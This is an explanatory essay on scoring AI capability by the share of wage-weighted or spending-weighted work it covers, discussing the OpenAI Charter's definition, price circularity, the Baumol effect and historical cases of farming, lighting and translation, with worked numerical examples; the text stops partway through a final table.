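# Wages and prices as a measure of AI capability

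## What it means to measure AI by the value of the work it can do

AI companies and forecasters often measure AI's capability by the share of paid work it can do. The best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI issued new principles in 2026 that put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the 2018 wording is still the usual example of an economic definition.

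The idea predates OpenAI, since Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. It would replace the Turing test, which a machine passes by being mistaken for a person in conversation. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could perform acceptably, as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a test that weights jobs by money rather than just counting them, in an interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). An employer takes on an agent for a month or three months, and if the employer decides to hire it and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role. Mann suggested applying the test to a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods used to calculate inflation, and said that passing for about 50% of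 "money-weighted jobs" would mark the arrival of transformative AI.

Scoring a system against the Charter's sentence requires a list of tasks, and the Charter does not specify whether manual work belongs on it. Each task also needs a weight, because "most" could mean most tasks, most workers, most hours or most money. The list and weights need a date, since the work that people paid for in 1900 was not the work they paid for in 2018. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supplies all three. It estimates how fast AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it, and it weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. Davidson lists weaknesses in this approach. It is hard to establish in practice what share of tasks AI can perform, the set of tasks in an economy keeps changing, and the measure has to specify the cost at which AI must do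 them.

### The formula, worked once

The usual weight is the wage bill, meaning the number of workers in an occupation times their pay. Economic coverage is then the share of the total wage bill that belongs to work AI covers:

Economic coverage = Σ (cᵢ × Wᵢ) ÷ Σ Wᵢ

Wᵢ is the wage bill of task or occupation i, and cᵢ is 1 if AI covers it and 0 if not. For example, suppose a town has three occupations.

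| Occupation | Workers | Yearly pay each | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Lawyers | 50 | $160,000 | $8 million |
| Cooks | 200 | $35,000 | $7 million |
| Total | 350 | | $20 million |

Suppose an AI system covers bookkeeping and legal work but not cooking. Its economic coverage is (5 + 8 + 0) ÷ 20, or 65%. It covers the work of 150 of the 350 workers, or 43%. The system therefore does "most" of the town's work by pay but less than half by headcount, and the Charter does not specify which measure to use.

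Studies differ in how they weight occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, weights each of nine sectors by its share of GDP and divides that weight among the sector's occupations by employment. Wages already enter the study's estimate of what each piece of output is worth, so using them again as weights would give well-paid occupations extra influence.

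Wages are also hard to use because employers pay for jobs, while AI mostly takes over tasks. O*NET, the US government database of what each occupation involves, lists a bookkeeper's tasks, but employers don't pay separate rates for matching invoices and spotting fraud. Anyone estimating how much of a job's value AI can cover task by task therefore has to divide the salary among the tasks. The obvious way is to divide it in proportion to the hours each task takes, but this values an hour of filing the same as an hour of judgement.

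### Able, allowed, used

Defining c in the formula involves a bigger choice than setting the weights, though a less visible one. "AI covers this work" can mean that a system can do the work to a stated standard (capability), that law, licensing and contracts allow it to (permission), or that people actually use it for the work (diffusion).

The same system can get three different scores in the invented town. It can keep books and do legal work, so it scores 65% on capability. If the town reserves legal work for licensed humans, bookkeeping is the only work the system is both able and allowed to do, and the score drops to 25%. If firms have also handed over only two-fifths of their bookkeeping so far, the system does $2 million of the town's $20 million of work, and the score is 10%.

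The example also shows why permission must be scored with care. No rule keeps AI out of the town's kitchens, so a score for permission alone would include cooking, which the system cannot do, and would come to 60%. Use is a matter of degree, so its score must either be a fraction or rely on a cut-off to decide between 1 and 0. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a cut-off in its measure of real-world use, which depends on whether the O*NET tasks involved appear at least four times in its index. The study compared what AI agents could do with what people used AI for in nine occupations, and found capability ahead of adoption.

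Most writers who have considered the choice prefer to measure capability rather than deployment. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that AGI should be defined by whether a system is capable of substituting for labour, not by how much labour it has actually replaced, because legal and social hurdles can hold back the deployment of a technically capable system. The paper also objects that the Charter's reference to economic value seems to imply that somebody has to deploy the system and realise the value. The research group AI Impacts similarly advises, "Think feasibility, not adoption", and sets aside advantages that come from simply being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. Nilsson had already revised his employment test in the same direction. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the revised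 version, which requires only that we could automate the jobs, partly because many of them will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did.

Capability still needs a condition on cost. A system that needs a million dollars of computing to draft a contract can do the task, but it is useless in practice, so AI Impacts distinguishes matching a human at any cost from matching one at human cost. The Open Philanthropy report includes cost in its definition. AI can "readily" perform a task only if organisations would find it profitable to change their workflow to use it, and could do so within a year if they gave it priority. This condition is sensible, but it means that prices affect c as well as W. Cheaper human labour makes the switch less profitable, which can change c from 1 to 0 even if the AI's abilities stay the same.

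National estimates of what AI can do also differ from estimates of what it is used for. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wage value, about $1.2 trillion a year, compared with 2.2%, about $211 billion, for visible adoption in computing and technology. Part of this fivefold gap comes from the choice of occupations, because only the larger figure includes administrative, financial and professional work across the country. The larger figure also rests on a loose standard for ability. A skill counts as automatable if tools exist that language models can use to perform relevant tasks, even if AI can't do a whole job to a professional's standard. Chopra and colleagues present the index as a map of technical exposure and warn against using it to infer job losses or adoption dates.

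### What a wage is the price of

A wage is the price of one more hour of work, and it depends on demand and supply. Employers will pay for another hour only if it brings in at least what it costs. Supply depends on how many people are able and allowed to do the work. Difficulty raises pay because few people acquire a hard skill, but a cap on training places also makes workers scarce, and no one can tell from the wage alone how much each contributes. A later section reviews the evidence from real occupations.

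Price and usefulness would also differ in a perfectly free market. The textbook example is that water, which keeps people alive, costs almost nothing, while diamonds, which are mostly ornamental, cost a great deal. This happens because price depends on what one more unit is worth to someone who already has plenty. A household might pay $100 for its first litre of water of the day if it had to, a dollar for its tenth, and a fraction of a cent for its two-hundredth, which goes on the garden. All 200 litres sell at the price of the last one, so the water bill is tiny compared with what the household would lose if it had no water.

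A wage bill is the number of hours worked times the price of the last hour. The people who run a city's water treatment may earn less in total than the people who write its advertisements. If so, an AI system that could do only the water treatment work would score lower than one that could do only the advertising work. These scores correctly measure how much of the city's pay AI could replace, but they are a very poor measure of how much the work matters.

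Work that nobody pays for has a weight of zero, so a system that could look after a child at home would get no credit for taking over from an unpaid parent. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues more generally that the Charter's definition assumes other kinds of work are less valuable, and that this is a judgement about what matters. Morris and colleagues raise a related doubt about artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, but grant that markets may reflect these indirectly, through book sales or the success of chief executives.

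### A yardstick that moves, and one that AI moves

Critics make two objections to economic coverage, and they tend to run them together.

One problem is that the weights can change over time for any reason, including reasons unrelated to AI, so the same system can get different scores at different dates. Suppose the invented town relaxes its bar exam, the number of lawyers doubles to 100, and their pay falls to $60,000. The legal wage bill drops from $8 million to $6 million, and the system's coverage, read as a measure of capability, falls from 65% to 61%, even though contracts are no easier or harder to draft.

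Whether a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI depends on the date, because the work people do changes over time. *AGI Defined*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, argues that the definition would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70% of the world's work. The example doesn't quite fit, since a tractor needs a driver and so isn't "highly autonomous", and 70% of work is not 70% of pay. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the computer scientist Togelius (2024) also shows the dependence on date by imagining a language model carried into the distant past, where most people are milking cows and harvesting wheat and the economy can support only a few advisers. The model would have the same abilities as today but very little economic use.

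The other objection is that the measure is circular, because AI changes the wages and prices used to score it. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, competition lowers the price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this in a theoretical model. In the model, the cost of automating work whose results are easy to measure falls sharply as computing power grows. The price of the output falls towards the cost of the computing, and pay for people doing the same work falls with it. The task then counts for less in the measure because AI does it well. Work that machines have not made cheaper can also take a growing share of spending, which economists call the Baumol effect.

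Togelius goes further, arguing that people whose work loses its value find other work, and that it seems preposterous to suppose a technology would be better than us at whatever we took up in response to it. On this view, no system can ever outperform humans at most valuable work, because the work that counts as valuable shifts to whatever humans still do better. The history behind this is sound, but it covers only machines that each did a few things. A system that could learn new occupations as quickly as people invent them would take the new work too, and we can't tell from the history of ploughs and looms whether such a system is possible.

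The standard way to deal with circularity is to weight tasks by their value at a date before AI changed it, as the Open Philanthropy report does with 2020 values. Falling prices then no longer lower the score, but the list of tasks becomes outdated as new work appears.

### What the measure is good for

The argument for measuring AI in money is that it tracks something people care about. Mann wanted a sign that AI was transforming society and the economy, rather than a test of whether it could do everything a person can. An estimate of the share of paid work AI can do can also be converted roughly into economic output. The Open Philanthropy report starts from a world GDP of about $100 trillion, half of it paid to labour, and infers that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year. Money is also a common unit, so a scorer can add the value of tax returns to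 that of contracts without first deciding which takes more intelligence.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, accepts this as the strongest defence of economic definitions but objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap and runs at scale, without matching anything in the worker's mind, while another can match human thinking in a field with no labour market. Defining general intelligence by its effect on the market therefore mixes a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. Such a definition may suit a forecast of job losses, but using it to measure cognition requires an argument.

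The paper grades definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria, according to how well each could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. The Charter gets "partial" on all five. It compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, or how cheaply and quickly the work must be done. It also has no procedure for reinterpreting the baseline as jobs change. The grades are one person's, and Aguilera Briones says independent raters have yet to test them, but anyone who applies the Charter's definition will run into the same gaps.

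The objection about cognition is strongest against people who use "AGI" to mean a kind of mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) avoids it by testing the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, and describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The objection is weaker against someone who only wants to know how much paid work AI could do, since that person never claimed to be measuring thought. However, Aguilera Briones finds that economic definitions can't be used to judge current systems without evidence that AI is substituting for labour, and doubts that anyone can establish what is feasible without deployment. If that is right, assessing what AI can do requires evidence of where firms have used it, which depends partly on what the rules allow.

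## Farming, lighting and translation: the price of work that machines take over

The objection that economic coverage is circular depends on the historical claim that when machines take over a kind of work, its price falls and the work counts for less. This happened to US farming in the twentieth century. It also happened to British lighting in the twentieth century, but probably not in the nineteenth, when light became far cheaper and people still spent at least as large a share of their income on it. Translation is going through the same change now.

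### Farming

In 1900, 41% of US workers had jobs in agriculture, and farms used 21.6 million horses, mules and other work animals, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005). By 1960, US farms had 4.7 million tractors and only 3 million working horses and mules. By the late 1960s, machines routinely harvested cotton, tomatoes and sugar beets. Farming's share of the economy shrank throughout this period.

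| Year | Farming's share of US workers | Farming's share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | no figure |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% |
| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 2000 (workers), 2002 (GDP) | 1.9% | 0.7% |

US farm output was 210% higher in 2023 than in 1948, while farm labour was 76% lower, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*. Each unit of labour therefore produced about 13 times as much. Tractors explain only part of this gain, because farmers also had better seed and livestock, and their total use of fertiliser, energy, feed and other bought-in materials roughly doubled.

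Suppose that someone in 1930 had imagined a fleet of machines able to do all farm work, and had scored it by farming's share of GDP. The fleet would have covered 7.7% of the economy. The same fleet would have scored 0.7% in 2002, a fall of more than nine-tenths with no change in what it could do. Real farm machinery improved enormously between those dates, so the score would have been falling while the ability it was meant to measure was rising. (GDP shares are only a stand-in for wage bills here, since farm income also includes rent and profit.)

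By headcount, the fleet would have scored 21.5% in 1930, nearly three times as much. The result also depends on how broadly the scorer defines the task. US households still spent 12.9% of their budgets on food in 2024, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*. But the agency estimates that farms added only 6.7 cents of the value in each dollar spent on domestically produced food that year. Most of the rest pays for work such as processing, selling and serving the food. "Feeding people" is therefore still a large part of the economy, but a scorer who lists tasks as narrowly as "growing food" will find that the mechanised ones make up almost none of it.

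Cheaper food is also only part of the reason farming shrank. People can eat only so much, so they spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price stays the same. The economist Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, reports an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) that rising incomes account for over 75% of the historical shift of economies from one sector to another, and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. The estimate is for such shifts in general rather than for US farming alone, but it weakens the circularity objection. If most of the fall in farming's weight came from people growing richer, most of it would have happened even if tractors had made food no cheaper compared with other things. That part of the fall would have had little to do with what farm machines could do. The two causes overlap, though, since cheaper food helped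 make people richer.

### Light

The price of light is harder to establish than the price of wheat, because people buy candles, gas or electricity rather than light. In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus measured how much light a given amount of fuel produced, so that he could convert the price of the fuel into a price of light. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the flicker with a light meter. He then did the same with a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil.

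Nordhaus measured the price of light per lumen-hour, which is one lumen of light for one hour. By his figures, a wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700. He found that the price of light fell much further than the price of the fuels used to make it over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, because better lamps produced more light from the same amount of fuel. A price index based on candles, gas and electricity would leave out this improvement.

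Fouquet and Pearson (2012) tracked the price and use of light in Britain over three centuries in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*. In 2000 prices, a million lumen-hours fell from £8,000 in 1800 to £2.50 in 2000, a more than 3,000-fold drop. A 60-watt bulb gives roughly that much light if it burns for four hours every evening for a year. In 1800 it would have cost about four and a half years of average income. In 2000, someone earning the average income and working 2,000 hours a year could pay for it with about 18 minutes' work. The price has changed little since, and was £2.15 in 2023 according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*.

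Fouquet and Pearson also estimated how much light people used. Multiplying the price by the amount gives spending per person, and dividing that by average income gives light's share of income.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
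| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

Between 1800 and 1900 the price of light fell by 97%, and the share of income spent on it rose fourfold. Over the next hundred years the price fell by another 99%, and the share dropped to a tenth of its 1900 level. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that the early Victorians were short of light and that cheap gas, and later kerosene for poorer households, let them do new things after dark, such as working, studying and going out. By the middle of the twentieth century people saw these activities as ordinary, and cheaper light gave them less reason to buy more.

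The early figures are rough. Fouquet and Pearson write elsewhere in the same paper that people spent about 1% of their income on light before the rise, but their table implies 0.5% for 1800. Their earlier paper, *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), estimated that light use per person grew 6,500-fold between 1800 and 2000, while the 2012 figures imply nearly 12,000-fold growth.

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008) read the history differently. In *The World's Appetite for Light*, they combined data from six continents and concluded that the use of light is proportional to income and inversely proportional to price. If so, light should take a constant share of income however cheap it becomes. The British figures in their table don't fit this very well, since they imply shares of 1.7% in 1800, 0.5% in 1850, 2.1% in 1900, 1.0% in 1950 and 0.3% in 2000. These shares match Fouquet and Pearson's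 from 1900 onwards, but the match is weak confirmation because Tsao and colleagues took their British estimates of light use from Fouquet and Pearson's earlier work. The two series conflict before 1900. In both, however, light took at least as large a share of income in 1900 as in 1800, although its price had fallen about thirtyfold. A large fall in price therefore doesn't always reduce a good's weight in the economy.

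### The Baumol effect

When mechanised work takes a smaller share of spending, other work must take a larger one. The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why this extra spending goes to the work that machines have improved least. His best-known example was the string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it ever did.

The argument starts with two kinds of work, one where output per worker grows quickly and one where it hardly grows. Workers can move between them, so employers in the slow sector have to roughly match the fast sector's pay. A factory can cover higher wages by producing more per worker, but a quartet can't, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying concerts and goods in about the same proportions, they will spend a growing share of their money on concerts, and a growing share of workers will have to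 be musicians.

Coey (2025) gives a simple version of this with two products, houses and computer code, which people always want in equal amounts. Suppose there are 100 workers. At first, a builder makes one house a year and a programmer writes one unit of code a year, so 50 people do each job. Builders' productivity never changes.

| Code per programmer | Builders | Programmers | Houses and units of code, each | Code's share of spending |
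|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

A machine that could write all the code would cover half of this economy in the first row and 1% in the last. Because productivity in housebuilding stands still, houses become ever more expensive relative to code, which is why economists often call the effect Baumol's "cost disease". Total output also levels off as it approaches 100 houses, however good the programmers become.

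Coey thinks people draw the wrong lesson from the disease. Suppose buyers are a little more flexible than in the table, so they buy more code as it gets cheaper, but not enough to keep up their spending on it. The amount of code then grows enormously and people may become much richer, but code's share of spending still goes to zero. Statisticians usually measure economic growth by weighting each sector's growth by its current share of spending, so measured growth goes to zero too. Coey notes in passing that it need not do so if statisticians value output at fixed prices, which the next section shows with the example of a small economy.

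### The condition

Baumol's argument depends on how people respond when prices change. As Coey points out, Baumol assumed in 1967 that an economy keeps producing goods in fixed proportions. But Baumol also granted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, and that the productivity of these substitutes had "increased spectacularly". People who are content with a recording don't need to pay the rising price of a live quartet.

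The elasticity of substitution, s, is a measure of this willingness to switch. If one good becomes 1% cheaper compared with another, people buy about s% more of it relative to the other. When s is the same at all prices, the ratio in which they buy two goods is

x₁ ÷ x₂ = k × (p₁ ÷ p₂)^(−s)

where x is the quantity, p is the price and k is a constant that reflects tastes. Spending is price times quantity. Multiplying both sides by p₁ ÷ p₂ therefore gives the ratio of spending:

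p₁x₁ ÷ p₂x₂ = k × (p₁ ÷ p₂)^(1 − s)

A good's share of spending is thus proportional to its price raised to the power 1 − s, with the shares scaled to add up to 100%. If s is below 1, the exponent is positive, so a good's share falls as it gets cheaper. If s is 1, the share stays the same. If s is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the share rises as the good gets cheaper. For example, suppose a task takes 20% of spending, and a machine cuts its price by 90% while other prices stay the same.

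| Elasticity of substitution | The task's new share of spending |
|---|---|
| 0 (people buy fixed proportions) | 2% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 71% |

A machine's success at a task can lower or raise the task's weight in the economy, so the same machine, doing the same task equally well, could end up covering 2% of the economy or 71%. Critics who object that economic coverage is circular usually write as though success must lower the weight. The measure is just as circular when success raises the weight, but it then overstates the machine's capability.

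For lighting, s has been above 1 in some periods and below 1 in others. Fouquet and Pearson estimated the percentage by which people bought more light when its price fell by 1%, after allowing for changes in income. For a good that takes only a percent or two of spending, this figure is nearly the same as s. It was about 1.2 until the 1840s, rose to 1.7 in the 1860s, dropped below 1 around 1900, and stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest of the twentieth century. If we put the averages into the formula, light's share rises from 0.5% to 1.9% over the nineteenth century and falls from 2.0% to about 0.35% over the twentieth. The shares in the table above were 2.0% in 1900 and 0.2% in 2000. The formula fits partly because the elasticities come from the same data, and Fouquet and Pearson warn that their method might have produced some of the pattern. The formula also leaves out income, which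 had a strong effect. In the 1890s, people whose incomes rose by 10% bought about 35% more light.

Nobody in 1800 could have known the elasticity for light in 1860, because many of the uses that later raised demand did not yet exist. The same problem applies to work that AI makes cheap. If legal advice became a hundred times cheaper, people might use about as much as they do now and spend the savings on something else, or they might start consulting a lawyer before every purchase. With the same AI system, legal work's share of the economy would shrink in the first case and could grow in the second.

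### An economy where machines do almost everything

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's argument to an economy that automates one task after another. People do each task until a machine can, and from then on capital (machines and software) does it alone. The economy needs all the tasks, and s is below 1, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Write β for the fraction of tasks that machines have taken over, K for the amount of capital and L for the number of workers. With the equation rewritten in terms of s, income divides between capital and labour as follows:

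capital's share ÷ labour's share = (β ÷ (1 − β))^(1/s) × (K ÷ L)^((s − 1)/s)

The first part grows as machines take over more tasks, which raises capital's share of income. The second part shrinks as capital becomes more plentiful, because the exponent is negative when s is below 1. Cheaper capital lowers the price of automated goods, and people spend a smaller share of their money on them.

Suppose s is 0.5, machines do half of all tasks, and there are two units of capital per worker. The first part is then 1 and the second is ½, so capital earns one-third of all income and labour two-thirds. If machines take over nine-tenths of tasks, the first part rises to 81, and capital's share stays at one-third only if capital per worker also grows 81-fold. Capital's share therefore depends on how fast tasks are automated relative to how fast the automated ones become cheaper.

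In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at around one-third. In this model, capital's share of income equals the share of GDP that comes from automated goods, so machines end up doing nearly all the tasks but producing about a third of the economy's output by value. Workers move into the few remaining tasks, which everyone still needs, and still earn about two-thirds of all income.

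If the scorer weighted tasks by current spending, an AI system in that economy would never meet the requirement in OpenAI's Charter to perform "most economically valuable work". Weighting by current wages would give an even stranger result. Capital does the automated tasks alone, so all wages are paid for tasks that machines can't yet do. The system's coverage would be 0% on the first day of automation and still 0% when only one task in a thousand was left. Spending and wages can diverge in practice too. The Victorians spent more and more on light, but much of the money went to gas companies rather than candle-makers.

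In the simulation, the tasks that machines took over early keep losing value, and the automated share of GDP holds at one-third only because machines keep taking over more tasks. A system that could do everything on a fixed list of tasks would therefore seem to get worse from one decade to the next if it were measured by the value of those tasks.

The one-third figure depends on the model's settings. Aghion and colleagues note that capital's share can reach 100% if automation is fast enough relative to investment, and that the effect of automation on labour and capital reverses if s is above 1. If machines take over every task, no human bottleneck remains and growth can accelerate without limit. Aghion and colleagues also say that economists don't know enough to predict which side of the race will win. The model therefore proves only that a very capable AI could have a small weight at current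 prices.

Another reason Imas expects the human share to hold up is that customers sometimes want a person to do the work. Starbucks tried running its shops with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and is hiring more baristas per shop. In an experiment Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one. If people spend more on human-made goods and services as they get richer, a growing part of the economy will be work that people pay extra for because a human did it, and an AI system can't earn that extra amount by getting better at the task.

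### Translation

Translators have had usable software for their work for longer than most professionals. Google launched Translate in 2006 and released it as a phone app in 2010, and language models such as ChatGPT followed from late 2022. Whether translators have lost work as a result depends on the figures and the period examined.

Michigan Public (2024) reported in June that machine translation between major languages had been very good for years, but that the predicted collapse in translators' jobs had still not come, even at the language-learning company Duolingo. The job was proving hard to automate fully. This was a fair reading at the time, but the figures have since worsened. According to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, translators' and interpreters' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. Their numbers grew steeply until about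 2010, barely grew for the next decade, and have fallen markedly in the last five years. Their pay relative to the national average peaked around 2010, and it is now consistently below that average for the first time.

These figures count only employees, but much translation work is freelance. The number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT came out, according to the Online Labour Index, which the Financial Times cites.

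Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two economists at Oxford, tried to find out how much of the earlier slowdown machine translation had caused. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States with different levels of Google Translate use after 2010. Translator employment was weaker where people used it more. The link might not be causal, since areas with many immigrants, say, could differ in both respects. So they also used an instrumental variable, something that affects use of the tool but should have no other connection with translators' jobs, and the result supported the same conclusion. In *Lost in translation* (2025), their summary for VoxEU, they add that better machine translation also reduced employers' demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs.

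An essay for Convoco estimates that machine translation led to the loss of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. These are mostly jobs that were never created, because the estimate compares actual employment with what it would have been without machine translation. The estimate is therefore compatible with Michigan Public's report that no mass layoffs had happened. It may be too low, because a translator in Ohio can lose work when a client in New York starts using Google Translate, and a comparison between Ohio and New York will miss part of that loss.

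Translators' rates have dropped much faster than the number of translators. The Financial Times reports that agencies have switched from paying people to translate from scratch to paying them to correct a machine's draft, known as post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, said that one large agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this switch. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in that field had roughly halved their rates per word. These accounts come from a few people with reason to be unhappy, so they show that such cuts happen but not how large the average cut has been.

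A lower rate doesn't reduce total spending if buyers purchase enough extra work. At $1.50 a minute instead of $5, the agency would spend as much on subtitlers as before if it bought 3.3 times as many minutes. On the online marketplaces, however, the number of projects fell. If rates there also halved and the projects stayed the same size, spending on them fell by about three-quarters.

According to the Convoco essay, the US translation industry's total revenue rose about 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Customers were spending more dollars on translation even though machines were holding down the number of translators. But the US economy grew by more than 40% in dollars over the same period, and by about a fifth after inflation, so translation's share of it fell whether or not the industry's figures are adjusted for inflation. The formula predicts this fall for a service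 that gets cheaper when s is below 1. We can't measure s from it, though, because other things also changed the demand for translation in those years, and the figures end before ChatGPT was released.

Translators' weight in economic coverage depends on their share of the wage bill, not on the industry's revenue. That share equals their share of all jobs multiplied by the ratio of their pay to average pay. Their share of jobs has fallen by almost a fifth from its peak, and their relative pay has fallen too, so their weight is probably down by more than a fifth. Machine translation improved a great deal in the same years. A system that translated perfectly would therefore add less to AI's economic coverage today than it would have a decade ago.

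The fall in pay is not a reliable measure of how good the machines have become. The Financial Times reports that more companies are leaving out the human check because they are increasingly satisfied with the raw output. This is evidence that machine translation is spreading, but the translations may have improved, the companies may have lowered their standards, or both. The newsletter calls the replacement "often inferior". Only a test against a stated standard could show how much of the change is due to better machines.

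Pay has also stopped reflecting the difficulty of translators' work. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, said that checking a machine's draft properly was "two or three times harder than pure translation work" and paid half as much. The translator has to read the original and the draft side by side without trusting either. Many experienced translators refuse to do this work, and less skilled people are taking their place.

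A theory by David Autor and Neil Thompson, which Imas summarises, explains part of this. When machines take over the easier tasks in a job, as accounting software did for bookkeeping clerks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. When machines take over the harder tasks, as stock-control systems did in warehouses, more people can do what remains, so pay falls and employment grows. In translation, pay has fallen and less skilled workers have arrived, as the theory predicts, but employment has also fallen, presumably because customers don't want enough extra translation to make up for the work that machines have taken over.

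The theory implies that equally capable machines can raise or lower an occupation's wage, depending on which of its tasks they take over. It also means that a 2026 wage table no longer gives the price of translating a text, because much of the work it records under "translator" is correcting machine translations. Anyone who uses that wage to value an AI system's translations is using the price of a different job.

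## One small economy scored at old prices and at new prices

When AI changes what work costs, anyone who scores AI by the value of that work has to decide which year's prices to use. An invented economy shows how much this choice affects the score. It has 300 workers and three tasks: bookkeeping, tutoring and cutting hair. At first 100 people do each task, each worker produces one unit a year, and every unit costs $1, so total spending is $300, split equally among the tasks. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so when one task gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total.

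AI then learns one task a year, in that order, and cuts that task's price to one cent a unit. Customers switch to the AI immediately. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, where a unit still costs $1.

### Three scores for the same machine

At old prices, the weights stay as they were before AI arrived. The system covers $100 of the original $300 in year one, $200 in year two and all $300 in year three, so it scores 33%, 67% and 100%.

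At new prices, the weights are the shares of spending after AI has changed the prices. A task's share is proportional to its price raised to the power 1 − s, by the formula in the previous section, and here that is the square root of the price. A task that costs one cent gets a weight of √0.01, or 0.1, and a task that costs $1 gets a weight of 1.

Year one: 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1 + 1) = 4.8%

Year two: (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ (0.1 + 0.1 + 1) = 16.7%

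Year three: (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 100%

Adding up the spending gives the same answer. In year one the 300 workers split evenly between tutoring and haircuts and produce 150 units of each, worth $300 in total. Bookkeeping costs a hundredth as much as tutoring, so with an elasticity of 0.5 people buy ten times as much of it. They buy 1,500 units for $15, or 4.8% of the $315 they now spend.

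A scorer could also use the wages that employers still pay people. In year one, all $300 of wages goes to tutors and hairdressers. The AI can do neither job, so its score is 0 ÷ 300, or 0%. In year two, everyone cuts hair, and the score is 0% again. In year three, nobody earns a wage, so the score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

| | Old prices | Share of spending at new prices | Share of wages still paid to humans |
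|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 33% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Year two | 67% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Year three | 100% | 100% | undefined |

The score based on remaining wages is circular because a task counts only while someone earns a wage for it, so AI removes each task from the measure by taking it over. Before the first customer tried the bookkeeping system, bookkeepers earned $100 of the $300 in wages, and the system would have scored 33%. Its score fell to 0% as customers adopted it, although it kept books no worse than before. A scorer who updates the weights every year from official wage statistics uses a milder version of this measure.

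The share of spending still includes what people pay for the AI's work, so it doesn't automatically fall to zero. But it depends on demand as well as ability. If the elasticity is 2 instead of 0.5, the exponent 1 − s becomes −1, and a price of one cent gives a weight of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. The year-one score is then 100 ÷ (100 + 1 + 1), or 98%, compared with 4.8% at an elasticity of 0.5. The system can only keep books in both cases, and the scores differ because of how much extra bookkeeping its customers want.

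The score also depends on competition. Suppose one company owns the AI and charges 90 cents, just low enough to undercut the bookkeepers. The weight is √0.9, or 0.95, and the score is 0.95 ÷ 2.95, or 32%, even though the system does the same work at the same cost to its owner. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more generally that prices, wages and profits describe how institutions assign claims on what an economy produces, and that a firm with market power can take in revenue without creating the value behind it.

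### Old prices need old quantities

"At old prices" is still ambiguous. The 33% score applies old prices to the amounts people bought before AI, but a scorer could also apply them to the amounts people buy now. In year one, people buy 1,500 units of bookkeeping, 150 of tutoring and 150 haircuts. At $1 each, the AI's share is 1,500 ÷ 1,800, or 83%. Or the scorer could apply new prices to the old amounts. The 100 units of bookkeeping would be worth $1 in total and everything else $200, so the AI's share would be 1 ÷ 201, or 0.5%.

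| Year-one score | Old quantities | New quantities |
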